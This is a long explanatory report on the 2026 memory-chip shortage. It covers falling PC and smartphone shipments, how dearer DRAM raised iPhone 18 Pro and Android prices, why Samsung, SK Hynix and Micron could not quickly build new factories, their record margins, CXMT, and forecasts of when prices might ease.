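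Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which also complicates the comparison because it gave many companies and households a reason to replace old PCs around that time. Gartner (2025) named this as the main reason shipments grew by 8.2% in the third quarter of 2025. The decline a year later was therefore from an unusually high level. Gartner's figures imply a fall of 13–16% from the third quarter of 2024, depending on how its later revisions affected the older numbers. Shipments also grew by 9.3% in the fourth quarter of 2025, which Gartner (2026) attributed to Windows upgrades and to stocking up before memory prices rose.

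HP told analysts that the replacement of Windows 10 machines was winding down by November 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). PC sales would probably have weakened in 2026 even if memory had stayed cheap. A shortage of processors, higher freight costs caused by conflict in the Middle East and a worsening economy also held the market back.

Gartner's Banerjee blames the third-quarter decline on higher prices and the scarcity of cheap models "rather than excess inventory", while IDC ranks early stocking first among the causes. HP's planned promotions support IDC's view that stocks were high, since a company short of machines has no need to discount them. But the early stocking was a response to rising memory prices, and distributors would have sold their stock sooner if PCs had still cost what they did in 2025. The causes cannot be fully separated, and none of these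 firms estimates how many sales higher prices alone prevented.

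## How dearer memory raised smartphone prices

The average smartphone will cost $581 in 2026, 27.6% more than in 2025, according to the August forecast in IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). IDC expected a 17% rise for PCs. Roughly half of the rise in the average smartphone price came from makers selling far fewer cheap phones, because memory had become too expensive to put in them, so the increase doesn't mean that most phones went up by a quarter. Apple, for example, left iPhone prices unchanged when it raised its other prices in June, and in September it charged only $100 more for the iPhone 18 Pro than for the previous model.

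### Why memory matters more in a cheap phone

Phone makers have to compete for LPDDR with companies building AI servers. Unlike some laptop owners, phone owners cannot add RAM later, so anyone whose phone has too little must put up with it or buy another.

RAM and storage used to make up 10–15% of the cost of a phone's parts. By 2026 their share had reached 30–40%, according to TrendForce figures in Wccftech's *Memory Costs Now Make Up Nearly Half Of A Given Smartphone’s BOM*, whose headline overstates them. In low-end phones the share passed 65% in the second quarter, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). The share is higher in these phones because the difference in price between cheap and expensive phones is much larger than the difference in memory.

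According to Gotechtor, TechInsights estimated that Apple paid about $39 for the 12GB of RAM in an iPhone 17 Pro and $13 for 256GB of storage. TechInsights projected that the same amounts would cost $145 and $51 in the iPhone 18 Pro. The table applies those prices per gigabyte to a hypothetical $150 phone whose other parts cost $70.

| | $150 phone | $1,099 iPhone 17 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| RAM and storage | 4GB and 128GB | 12GB and 256GB |
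| Their cost at the old prices | $20 | $52 |
| Their cost at the new prices | $74 | $196 |
| Increase | $54 | $144 |
| Increase as a share of the retail price | 36% | 13% |
| All other parts | $70 | $530 |
| Memory and storage as a share of all parts | 22%, rising to 51% | 9%, rising to 27% |
| Left from the retail price after paying for parts | $60, falling to $6 | $517, falling to $373 |

The cost of the iPhone's memory rose by more in dollars, but Apple could have kept the price at $1,099 and still had $373 left for everything else. If the maker of the cheap phone kept its price at $150, it would have $6 left for assembly, shipping, the retailer's share and its own profit. It would have to charge about $204 to be no worse off, and many people who buy a $150 phone cannot afford that.

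The example probably understates what memory and storage cost in the cheap phone, since a small maker is unlikely to get Apple's prices. Their share of the total is also below IDC's 65%, but many low-end phones cost much less than $150. If the other parts cost $40 instead of $70, the share would be 65%.

### Mobile DRAM prices

Mobile DRAM prices rose fastest in the first half of 2026. In May, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) put the second-quarter increase at 78–83% for LPDDR5X, the newer type, and at least 70–75% for the older LPDDR4X, which many cheaper phones use. Samsung sought its whole increase at once, while SK Hynix raised prices in smaller steps.

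TrendForce expected mobile DRAM prices as a whole to rise only 8–13% in the third quarter. If both types rose by that much, the price of LPDDR5X rose 92–107% over the two quarters, and the price of LPDDR4X rose at least 84–98%. Phone makers would then have been paying about twice as much in the summer as in the winter, when prices were already high.

Phone makers accepted chipmakers' quotes almost unconditionally in the first half of the year. By August they held 12–14 weeks of memory on average, according to TrendForce, so they could dispute quotes and keep building phones for months without agreeing to a new price. As with laptops, phones built in August could contain memory bought in May.

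Phone makers' memory stocks were high partly because of long-term purchase agreements. In May, TrendForce doubted that phone makers could buy all the memory they had agreed to take, since they were planning to build fewer phones. In August, phone makers were still trying to take the full amount, because that would give them priority when supply tightened in 2027. Some were therefore buying memory faster than they needed it.

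### The iPhone 18 Pro, from forecast to launch

On 10 August, TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026) estimated that the parts of a 256GB iPhone 18 Pro would cost about 38% more than those of its predecessor. Memory's share of the parts cost had risen from around 10% to about 34% in a year. These figures imply that memory accounted for nearly all of the increase. If the old parts cost $100, including $10 for memory, the new ones would cost $138, including $47 for memory.

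TrendForce expected Apple to accept a lower margin, as it had with the MacBook. On 3 September, TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) forecast that prices would rise by around 10–20%. The often-repeated forecast of a $150–200 increase comes from MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Prices Estimated Ahead of September 9 Apple Event*, which converted TrendForce's narrower June range of 14–18% into dollars. TrendForce's September range works out to an increase of $110–220 for the Pro.

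Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September at $1,199, and the larger Pro Max at $1,299. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Starts at $1,199, Pro Max at $1,299* (2026) reports that both cost $100 more than the year before, as Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had predicted. The increases, 9% and 8%, were just below TrendForce's range. IDC had expected an increase of at least $150, and its *iPhone Event* (2026) called the pricing Apple's most surprising announcement. Apple's first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, started at $1,999, below TrendForce's forecast of $2,099–2,299.

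Buyers who wanted a lot of storage paid much more, as MacRumors pointed out in *iPhone 18 Pro's $100 Price Increase is Actually $300* (2026). The table compares Apple's price increases with a rough estimate of its extra costs. The estimate uses TechInsights' figures for 256GB and assumes that storage costs the same per gigabyte in every version.

| Storage | Extra cost of memory and storage | Price increase | Difference |
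|---|---|---|---|
| 256GB | $144 | $100 | –$44 |
| 512GB | $182 | $100 | –$82 |
| 1TB | $258 | $300 | +$42 |
| 2TB (Pro Max) | $410 | $500 | +$90 |

By this estimate, Apple charged buyers of the two smaller versions less than the extra cost of memory and buyers of the two larger versions more. The advertised starting price therefore understates what some customers paid. Apple may have reasoned that people who want a terabyte of storage in their phone care less about the price.

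Estimates differ on how much Apple gave up on the basic model. TechInsights' figures imply that parts cost $144 (25%) more, so buyers covered about two-thirds of the increase, and the amount left after paying for parts fell from $517 to $473. TrendForce's estimate of a 38% increase, applied to the same starting cost of $582, comes to $221. In that case, buyers covered less than half, and the amount left fell to $396. TechInsights' projection leaves out the cost of any other new features, such as the camera's mechanical aperture.

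Apple may not have been the only company to lose money on the difference. TrendForce reported that Apple had been pressing suppliers of other components for lower prices, although the savings were unlikely to offset the higher cost of memory. TrendForce also expected Apple to rely more on subscriptions and cloud services for its profits, which makes it worth selling phones at a lower margin. Most Android phone makers have much less of that income to offset lower margins.

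### Was the iPhone 18 Pro delayed?

In early August, the journalist Tim Culpan reported in Culpium that Apple and its suppliers were rushing to get enough DRAM for the new iPhones. His article, *Apple is Scrambling for DRAM Weeks Ahead of Ultra, iPhone 18 Launch*, relied on unnamed sources, and other sites repeated it under headlines about delayed production.

The A20 Pro processor was on time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Apple's processors, was producing it in good numbers and with few defects, according to the passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *DRAM shortage reportedly delaying iPhone 18 Pro production, Apple concerned about supply*. The delay came at the next step, packaging, where TSMC joins the processor to its DRAM using a new process called WMCM. TSMC could not finish a package without the memory, so about $1 billion worth of processors was waiting there for DRAM.

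Late packaging might have left Foxconn and BYD, which assemble the circuit boards and finished phones in China, less time for their work, according to MacRumors' *Apple Scrambling to Secure Memory Ahead of iPhone 18 Pro Launch* (2026). TechSpot reported that people involved still expected to meet the first wave of demand, but worried about longer waits for online orders and stores running out.

The launch went ahead in September, and by the 24th MacRumors was reporting that some iPhone 18 Pro owners had a problem with Face ID. It is less clear whether Apple had as many phones to sell as it wanted. It shipped 56.5 million iPhones in the third quarter, the same as a year earlier, according to Omdia's figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. But Omdia attributes this to demand for the iPhone 17 and to shops stocking up before the expected price rise,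 so the new model could still have been in short supply.

The iPhone Duo, which uses the same processor, went on sale in late October, and Apple's stores had very few for collection at first. This is weak evidence of a memory shortage, since IDC had expected the Duo to be scarce because it is difficult to make.

Culpan's report is separate from Apple's decision to move the launch of the ordinary iPhone 18 to spring 2027. Kanchwala, in *iPhone 18 Base Variant Delayed To 2027, Manufacturer Confirms*, reports that the assembler Pegatron cited shortages of memory and other chips. Those shortages may have strengthened the case for waiting, but the plan was older. IDC already knew of the plan in late 2025 and listed it separately from the memory shortage, according to TelecomLead's *Global smartphone shipments to decline 0.9% in 2026*. In September 2026 IDC described it as a decision about the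 product range, with expensive iPhones released in autumn and cheaper ones in spring.

### How Android makers responded

Android makers raised prices, put less memory in some phones and stopped selling others. The mixture depended on how many cheap phones they sold.

Xiaomi shipped fewer older models in the first quarter of 2026 to avoid raising their prices sharply, according to I-Connect007's *Samsung, Apple Grow in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 4.1%*. In the second quarter it deliberately sold fewer low-end phones to protect its profits, and by the third it was also changing prices in many countries. OPPO and vivo kept raising prices in their main markets, which made it hard for shops to decide how many phones to order.

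Other makers tried to keep at least one phone priced below $200. IDC found that many of the Chinese brands were repackaging older models or going back from 5G to 4G phones. A shopper could therefore pay the same as in 2025 for an older model.

Makers were also putting less RAM in phones at every price level than they otherwise would have. TrendForce reported in May that 12GB was becoming standard in expensive phones as 16GB versions grew rarer, that mid-range phones were returning to 8GB, and that most entry-level phones had about 4GB. It still expected the average phone to have 8.5GB of RAM in 2026, 10% more than in 2025. Makers were building so few phones with 2GB, 3GB or 4GB that the average went up even while they cut the RAM in individual models.

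Samsung had an easier time, which IDC attributes to its securing memory early and selling many expensive phones, in which memory is a smaller share of the cost. According to Omdia, Samsung's cheaper Galaxy A phones also helped, because rivals were short of memory and charging more. Unlike Xiaomi, Huawei held its prices steady in China while competitors raised theirs, and its shipments grew by 19.9% in the second quarter.

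| Company | Second quarter (IDC) | Third quarter (Omdia) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | +8.1% | –5% |
| Apple | +14.9% | 0% |
| Xiaomi | –26.4% | –29% |
| OPPO | –17.1% | –39% |
| vivo | –19.6% | –33% |
| All makers | –7.4% | –20% |

Apple's year-on-year growth in the second quarter of 2026 came partly from people who bought an iPhone 17 because they feared higher prices later. Omdia counted 254.7 million phones shipped in the third quarter, the fewest for that quarter since 2013. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives almost the same number, 255.3 million, but a slightly larger fall from a year earlier. By Omdia's count, Samsung and Apple together had 45% of the market, up from about 37% a year earlier.

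The decline was worst in poorer countries. Shipments to Africa fell by 39%, and Omdia reported that some people were buying refurbished smartphones or, in some lower-income markets, basic phones. In India, the average price reached a record $315 in the second quarter while shipments fell by 11.1%, according to IDC's *India's Smartphone Shipments Fall 11.1% in Q2 2026* (2026). Shipments held up better in North America, where more people buy expensive phones and phone companies let them pay in instalments.

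### IDC's forecasts for 2026

IDC first forecast growth of 1.2% for 2026, then cut its forecast four times in a row. It first predicted a decline in December.

| Forecast | Change in shipments, 2026 | Average price, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | –0.9% | No figure |
| February 2026 | –12.9% | $523 |
| Spring 2026 | –13.9% | $550 |
| August 2026 | –16.7% | $581 |
| December 2026 | –14.0% | about $585 |

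The February price comes from ICTbusiness' *Smartphone Market Forecast to Decline 13 Percent in 2026*. The spring price comes from IT Brief Australia, which also mentions higher oil and transport costs caused by the war between the United States and Iran, so memory was not the only reason for that revision. The December price is calculated from IDC's forecast for 2027.

Omdia was less pessimistic than IDC in the summer. It expected shipments to fall by 12.2% and the average price to rise by 21% to $565, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Market to Shrink by 152 mn Units in 2026*. Both firms expected total spending on smartphones to rise by about 6% despite the fall in shipments.

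IDC's improved figure for 2026 may partly reflect phones held in stock rather than more people buying them, as happened with PCs in the spring. In August IDC had forecast a 27.2% fall for the second half of the year, whereas its December forecast implies a fall of about 21%. In October it noted that some makers had raised their production plans despite sluggish sales, because they expected components to be even harder to get in 2027.

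### Why the average price rose so much

As with PCs, the average price rises when the cheapest models disappear, even if no other phone's price changes. Three phones at $100, $400 and $700 cost $400 on average. Without the $100 phone, the average is $550.

IDC's August figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. They imply that makers shipped 1,267 million phones in 2025 at an average of $455, and would ship 1,055 million in 2026 at $581. If the 212 million phones no longer shipped had sold for $130 each in 2025, and the rest had kept their 2025 prices, the average would have risen to about $520. The loss of those cheaper phones would then account for $65 of the $126 increase, or about half.

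Folding phones also add about $13 to the average price. IDC expected makers to sell $42.0 billion worth of them in 2026, up from $26.7 billion, mainly because of the iPhone Duo. The remaining $48 of the increase comes from all other phones, whose average price rose by about 10%. That 10% reflects both higher prices and people choosing better models than they would have before.

Changing the assumed price of the missing phones to $100 or $150 makes little difference, since they then explain $71 or $61, respectively. It matters more whether the missing phones were cheap, and most probably were. Makers sold 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and shipments of such phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. IDC also expected Android shipments to fall by 24.3% over the year and iPhone shipments by only 1.3%.

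This helps explain how IDC's 27.6% figure fits with the American price index for smartphones, which was lower in July than a year earlier. The index compares the prices of similar phones, so it does not rise just because shops stop selling cheap ones. The United States also has fewer very cheap phones to lose than India or Africa, and iPhone prices had not yet gone up.

On 2 December, IDC forecast that the average price would rise by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, again partly because makers would pass on more of their costs and partly because they would sell fewer cheap phones (凤凰网 (2026), *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部*). IDC expected makers to raise prices by 10–30% (Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It also expected shipments to fall by 12.6% to 953 million, the lowest annual total since 2012 (Baburajan (2026), *Global Smartphone Market to Crash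 12.6% in 2027*). In the spring, it had forecast a fall of only 1.1% for 2027.

Phones under $200 account for more than the entire decline. Makers shipped 533 million of them in 2025, and IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Nearly one phone in five would still cost less than $200, so IDC went too far when it announced in August that the era of the cheap smartphone was over. Shipments of phones at $200 or more would grow from about 734 million to 773 million, but some of these would be the same phones at higher prices. A $180 phone that goes up to $210, for example, is still on sale but no longer in IDC's count of cheap phones.

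## Why chipmakers did not quickly make more

A new memory factory takes three to five years to go from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. To relieve the shortage of August 2026, chipmakers would have had to start building between 2021 and 2023, but for much of that time they were cutting production because of a slump. By the summer of 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were all building new factories, but most of these would produce nothing before 2027. The three companies were also making record profits from the shortage, so critics suspected they were in no hurry to end it.

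### From an empty site to a working factory

A memory factory needs permits, a large supply of electricity and a plant that makes ultra-pure water for rinsing the wafers. The Next Web names the permits and the water system among the reasons a factory takes at least three years.

A chip factory contains clean rooms, large halls whose filters remove almost all the dust from the air, because a single speck can ruin a chip. SK Hynix says its first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, is as tall as a 50-storey apartment block and will have six clean rooms. The company plans to open the first clean room in February 2027, three months ahead of schedule, and to keep investing in the building until the end of 2030.

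Most of the cost of a chip factory is its machines. Lithography tools use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and other tools deposit, etch and clean each layer. The building for Yongin's second factory, Y2, will cost 35.2 trillion won (about $25 billion), and its equipment could cost up to another 120 trillion won, according to Notebookcheck's *Don't read SK hynix's 54.3 trillion won fab plan as RAM price relief*. If the equipment does cost that much, the building will account for less than a quarter of the total.

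Once the machines are in place, engineers spend months adjusting them until enough of the chips work. Large customers also test the chips before accepting them. Micron vice-president Christopher Moore, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last*, said the company had broken ground on its first new Idaho factory three years earlier and would bring it online in mid-2027. He did not expect meaningful output until 2028 because of the remaining work on tools and customer approval.

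Cooper's explainer for Engadget said SK Hynix's two newest Korean plants would cost $38.1 billion and start production in June 2029 at the earliest. The $38.1 billion covers only the buildings. *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju* (Song, 2026) also gives June 2029, but as the date when Y2, the DRAM plant, opens its first clean room. SK Hynix will install the machines after that, so Y2 is unlikely to add much to the supply of memory before 2030. The other plant, M17 in Cheongju, will make NAND flash and should open its first clean room in December 2028.

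### The main projects

The table lists the largest projects. Micron's dates, except the one for its Taiwanese plant, come from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). The cost of Samsung's P5 comes from *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a Borecraft blog post that cites the Seoul Economic Daily. The date for P5 comes from PC Gamer's *The three big players in computer memory are all building new factories*. SK Hynix announced the cost and completion date of its M15X plant in an earlier statement. Amounts in won are converted at about 1,410 to the dollar.

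| Plant | Product | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung P5 (two factories), Pyeongtaek | Memory, including HBM | Over 160tn won ($113bn) | Online in 2028 |
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, including HBM | Over 20tn won ($14bn) | Building due to be complete in November 2025 |
| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin | DRAM | 31tn won ($22bn), building only | First clean room in February 2027 |
| SK Hynix M17, Cheongju | NAND flash | 19.1tn won ($14bn), building only | First clean room in December 2028 |
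| SK Hynix Y2, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | 35.2tn won ($25bn), building only | First clean room in June 2029 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | About $2bn for the existing factory | Mass production in 2027 |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | DRAM | – | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron expansion, Japan | DRAM | – | First output in second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND flash | – | First output in second half of 2028 |
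| Micron ID2, Idaho | DRAM | – | First wafers in late 2028 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM | – | First wafers in 2030 |

Micron's total spending, including on its other plants, was about $27 billion in the fiscal year to August 2026, according to a projection in Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*.

TrendForce's *SK hynix Unveils KRW 100T Cheongju Investment* (2026) puts the full plan for SK Hynix's M17 plant at 80 trillion won, about four times the cost of its building. Counting only the cost of the buildings therefore makes SK Hynix's plants look cheap next to Samsung's.

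Y1 may be the largest addition to capacity in the next few years. Notebookcheck expects it to process 360,000 wafers a month by the first half of 2030, about 17% of the 2.07 million a month that TechInsights estimated for the whole industry in 2025.

Micron bought the Tongluo factory in Taiwan, which already had a finished clean room, from the chipmaker PSMC. According to TrendForce, this saved more than a year compared with building a new factory. The first phase should add more than 10% to Micron's capacity in the second half of 2027. But such purchases are possible only when someone has a suitable building to sell, and few empty clean rooms exist worldwide.

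### More memory from existing factories

Chipmakers can also get more memory out of their existing factories by switching to newer manufacturing processes, which make memory cells smaller so that more bits fit on a wafer. If a new process fits 30% more bits on each wafer and a company converts half its production lines, its output rises by 15% from the same number of wafers.

The three large makers were relying mainly on this method for 2026 and 2027, according to TrendForce, which expected only modest increases in the number of wafers. Samsung was converting lines at its P4 plant in Pyeongtaek to its newest process, 1c. According to a Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki (2026), it wanted to process more than 200,000 wafers a month with 1c by the end of 2026, partly by adding machines. That would be about a third of the capacity DIGITIMES estimated for Samsung in 2025.

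Converting an existing line still takes 6–12 months, according to AlgeriaTech's *How AI Devoured the World's Memory Supply*. The line produces less during the work, and a new process usually starts with poor yields. Newer processes also tend to need more steps, and therefore more machines and floor space for the same number of wafers. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September that the industry needed new clean rooms as well as newer processes to close the gap with demand.

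Not all of the extra memory goes into laptops. Samsung intended the 1c process for HBM and other advanced DRAM, and HBM uses about three times as many wafers for the same capacity.

Few factories had spare capacity. Chipmakers use about 95% of their capacity in a boom and as little as 50% in a bad slump, according to SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania*. By 2026 they had long since reversed the production cuts of 2023.

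### What the shortage earned the makers

On 24 June 2026, Micron (2026) announced revenue of $41.5 billion for the three months to 28 May, about four and a half times as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, excluding the cost of pay in shares, rose from 39.0% to 84.9% over the same period. Memory that sold for $100 therefore cost Micron about $15 to make, compared with $61 a year earlier.

Micron's total manufacturing costs rose by only 10% over the year, from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion, so nearly all of the extra revenue was profit. Its gross margin rose to 87% the next quarter. SK Hynix's operating profit rose by 557% in a year.

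By the quarter to May, Micron's phone and PC unit had a higher gross margin (87%, up from 24%) than its cloud unit (83%). In the following quarter, the phone and PC unit had the highest operating margin in the company, at 88%, but was the only unit that shipped less memory than before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

Micron shipped less of its most profitable memory, possibly because it had promised chips to cloud companies that had signed long-term agreements and paid deposits. Another possible explanation is that phone and PC makers wanted less memory because they were building fewer devices and had large stocks. Even with a high margin on each chip, the next wafer might not have earned the most in that market, because extra supply could have pushed the price down.

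In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand of memory kits and drives, and stop shipping the products by the end of February 2026. It said it wanted to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. The closure did not reduce the number of chips Micron made, but home users lost one of the few kit brands with its own chip factories. Most other brands have to buy their chips from Micron, Samsung or SK Hynix.

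### Did the makers want prices to stay high?

AlgeriaTech argues that chipmakers had little reason to end a shortage that was "more profitable than abundance". Burke and colleagues at Gamers Nexus go further and think chipmakers want to get rid of the slumps in which memory used to become cheap.

Micron's accounts give this argument some support. In the quarter to May, the company's capital spending, after government incentives, was $7.1 billion. That was more than double the amount a year earlier, but it had fallen from 29% of revenue to 17%. Micron had $18.3 billion left after that spending and planned to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. However, spending more would not have given it another factory by August.

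The makers were cautious because they had been left with too much capacity and too few buyers after the boom of 2021. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year.

Investors had begun to worry about another slump by August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *SK Hynix $720bn bet meets a halved share price*, reports that the company's shares had lost half their value since June while it went ahead with the largest expansion in the history of memory. (The $720 billion covers far more than the two plants approved that month and will take many years to spend.)

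To limit its risk, SK Hynix will put up the buildings on a fixed schedule but add clean rooms and machines only as demand requires. The machines cost several times as much as the building, so the company can postpone most of the expense. If AI demand collapses, it will have a partly empty building instead of a ruinous debt. If demand holds up, it can install machines without first waiting two years for a building. SK Hynix could also use this arrangement to keep supply tight in 2029 if it preferred high prices, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was doing that or just being cautious.

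A simple example shows why three companies might each decide not to make more memory, even without an agreement. Suppose each company sells 100 units at $100 per unit, and each unit costs $15 to make. Suppose every 10% increase in total supply lowers the price by 20%. The table leaves out the cost of the new factories.

| | Profit of a maker that expands by 10% | Profit of a maker that does not |
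|---|---|---|
| Nobody expands | – | $8,500 |
| One maker expands | $8,617 | $7,833 |
| All three expand | $7,150 | – |

A maker that expands alone earns $117 more, which is too little to pay for a factory. If the price fell by 30% instead of 20% for every 10% of extra supply, even a maker that expanded alone would lose money. In a market with twenty makers, each would bear only a small part of the loss from lower prices and would have much more reason to build.

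The example assumes that rivals do not expand, but in 2026 they sped up their plans to do so. SK Hynix brought forward the completion of its four Yongin factories from 2045 to 2033. Samsung moved the groundbreaking for its second P5 factory from early 2027 to July 2026, according to Borecraft. A maker that waits risks losing customers to those that build, and the long-term agreements increase that risk by committing buyers for years.

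In July, SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won called memory prices "abnormally high" and said they had to come down for the chip companies' own sake, according to *Memory chip boss admits RAM prices are 'abnormally high'* (Morales, 2026). Very high prices encourage customers to design products with less memory and give new suppliers a chance to enter the market. Chey was considering a factory in the United States to expand supply.

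Memory makers have long been suspected of colluding to raise prices, and some once did. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) agreed to pay US fines of $300 million and $185 million for fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. A later lawsuit accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of jointly holding back supply in 2016 and 2017, but a US appeals court rejected it in 2022 because each company could have had its own reasons for acting as it did. Although the effect on prices is the same, the law treats an agreement to limit supply very differently from three companies each limiting it while watching the others.

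Chipmakers lacked the factories to prevent the high prices of August 2026, and they could not have built them in time even if they had started when the shortage began. The prices can therefore be explained without a conspiracy. Chipmakers' incentives matter more from 2027 on, when they have to decide how quickly to install machines in their new clean rooms.

### CXMT, the main supplier outside the big three

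China's CXMT was the only other company large enough to make much difference. Its share of DRAM revenue had reached about 10%, up six percentage points in a year, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Burke and colleagues. Taiwan's smaller makers were also doing well with older kinds of DRAM, but Nanya, Winbond and PSMC together had only 2.4% of industry revenue in the second quarter.

CXMT's listing in Shanghai on 27 July gave it a new way to raise money for factories. Omdia's James Zhao had told AFP that the shortage could help CXMT in conventional DRAM despite its lag in the most advanced technology. Laptops and phones do not need HBM, so CXMT can be useful to their makers without catching up completely.

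By August, HP, Asus and Acer were using CXMT's memory in a few notebook models. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*, which relies on reporting by Nikkei Asia, describes the volumes as small and says none of the models was on sale in the United States. Testing the chips takes months, and the PC makers had finished around the middle of the year.

Shoppers had little to gain from CXMT at first. It charged no less than Samsung, and PC makers could not book its memory beyond the current quarter. It was also reportedly giving priority to Huawei. In a shortage, a new supplier does not need to offer discounts, so it helps buyers mainly by adding to the total supply.

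PC makers also had reason to avoid offending their existing suppliers. An executive at one PC maker told Nikkei that "we dare not source too much from CXMT", because the company depended on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for nearly everything else. This fear shows how a shortage can protect the largest suppliers from competition, since buyers are most afraid of offending them when they most need an alternative. It is not evidence that any of the three had threatened to punish a customer.

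US export controls limit CXMT's access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which makes it harder for the company to move to newer processes and get more bits from each wafer. A law passed in December 2022 was also due to stop US government agencies, starting in December 2027, from buying electronics that contain CXMT's chips. The law does not stop households or private companies from buying them, but a PC maker that sells the same laptop to government and private buyers would still need a version without CXMT's memory, which is one reason to keep the chips out of all its American models.

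CXMT could still ease the shortage somewhat. If it makes a tenth of the world's DRAM, raising its output by a fifth would add 2% to world supply, about as much as the shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026. Much of the extra memory might stay in China, but buyers there would then need less from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Was supply about to shrink by 30–50%?

On 27 October, Han (2026) reported in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES that industry sources expected DRAM supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. Han added in the article, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that manufacturers were still restricting shipments.

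The sources cannot have meant that total output fell. In September, Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, and TrendForce expected the number of wafers to rise slightly. Estimates for 2026 also show growth, though the amounts differ widely. In June, Micron expected 20–25% for the year, while Counterpoint found growth of only about 4% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier.

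As another check, Micron expected revenue of about $61.5 billion in the quarter from September to November, 13% more than in the previous one. To reach that while shipping 30% less memory, it would have had to raise its average price by 62%. TrendForce was forecasting that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter.

The sources more likely meant the supply available to particular buyers. They may have meant consumer DRAM, which chipmakers had already cut sharply by the second quarter, or the memory sold to module makers and other customers without long-term agreements. Many of these companies are in Taiwan, where DIGITIMES has its contacts. In July, chipmakers were still delivering the volumes they had promised module makers for 2026, but those promises did not extend into 2027, when most of the period in Han's report falls.

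Total DRAM output can grow even when such buyers receive much less. If they had been getting a tenth of the industry's DRAM, cutting their supply by 30–50% would free 3–5% of world output for everyone else.

Chipmakers' inventories show no sign that they were keeping finished chips off the market, which "restrict" could also suggest. TrendForce described suppliers' inventories as historically low in the second quarter. Micron's were worth $8.6 billion at the end of May, only slightly more than the $8.4 billion of the previous August, although it was selling more memory. Chipmakers were selling the chips to other customers rather than to the module makers that supply shops.

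## When prices might fall: the forecasts and what followed

Most forecasts that shoppers saw in August 2026 had the memory shortage lasting until 2028 or later, and several came from companies making record profits from the shortage. By the end of November, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to start falling in early 2028 and NAND flash prices to fall in 2027, but retail RAM prices were still rising.

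### Forecasts available in August

Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, told analysts on 30 July that the shortage would get worse in 2027 and continue in 2028, according to The News International's *Samsung sees chip shortage lasting until 2028* (2026). Gangwar's *Planning to buy a new phone?* (2026) reports that Samsung thought a significant increase in supply was unlikely through 2028 because new factories take so long to build. Orders it could not fill in 2026 would also carry over into 2027. The company said it could not see much beyond 2029.

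Samsung stood to gain if customers believed this. It was negotiating five-year supply agreements with large prepayments, according to 董 in *三星电话会：存储供不应求“明年比今年更紧张”，60-70%产能分给长期协议，HBM4收入将占六成*, and a customer who expects years of shortage has more reason to sign. But Samsung also needs memory for its phones, and its mobile division had just reported its first quarterly loss. Samsung's shares rose by as much as 8.4% on the day of the forecast but closed slightly lower. An analyst quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026) said investors were asking how long the record profit margins could last.

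Cooper reported for Engadget on 15 August that SK Hynix's chief executive expected demand for memory to exceed supply beyond 2030. Cooper also cited Deloitte, which expected the shortage to last until 2030.

The same article quotes Micron with the year 2028 in square brackets, so it is unclear what the company had forecast. On its June earnings call, Micron (2026) said it expected "tight conditions to persist beyond calendar 2027". It thought supply would improve gradually in 2028 but could not say when supply would catch up with demand, according to Constellation Research's *Micron's Q3 surges, outlook raised for Q4*.

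TrendForce published two forecasts that got less attention. On 30 July, it forecast that DRAM supply would stay tight and prices firm in 2027, while NAND flash would become easier to get in the second half of that year, as reported in 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026). Two weeks later, in its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), TrendForce forecast that further ahead, the chipmakers' large expansions would push down contract prices and eventually the industry's revenue, but it gave no date.

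| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | June | Tight beyond 2027, with supply improving gradually in 2028 | Sells memory |
| Samsung | 30 July | Worse in 2027, continuing in 2028 | Sells memory, but also buys it for phones |
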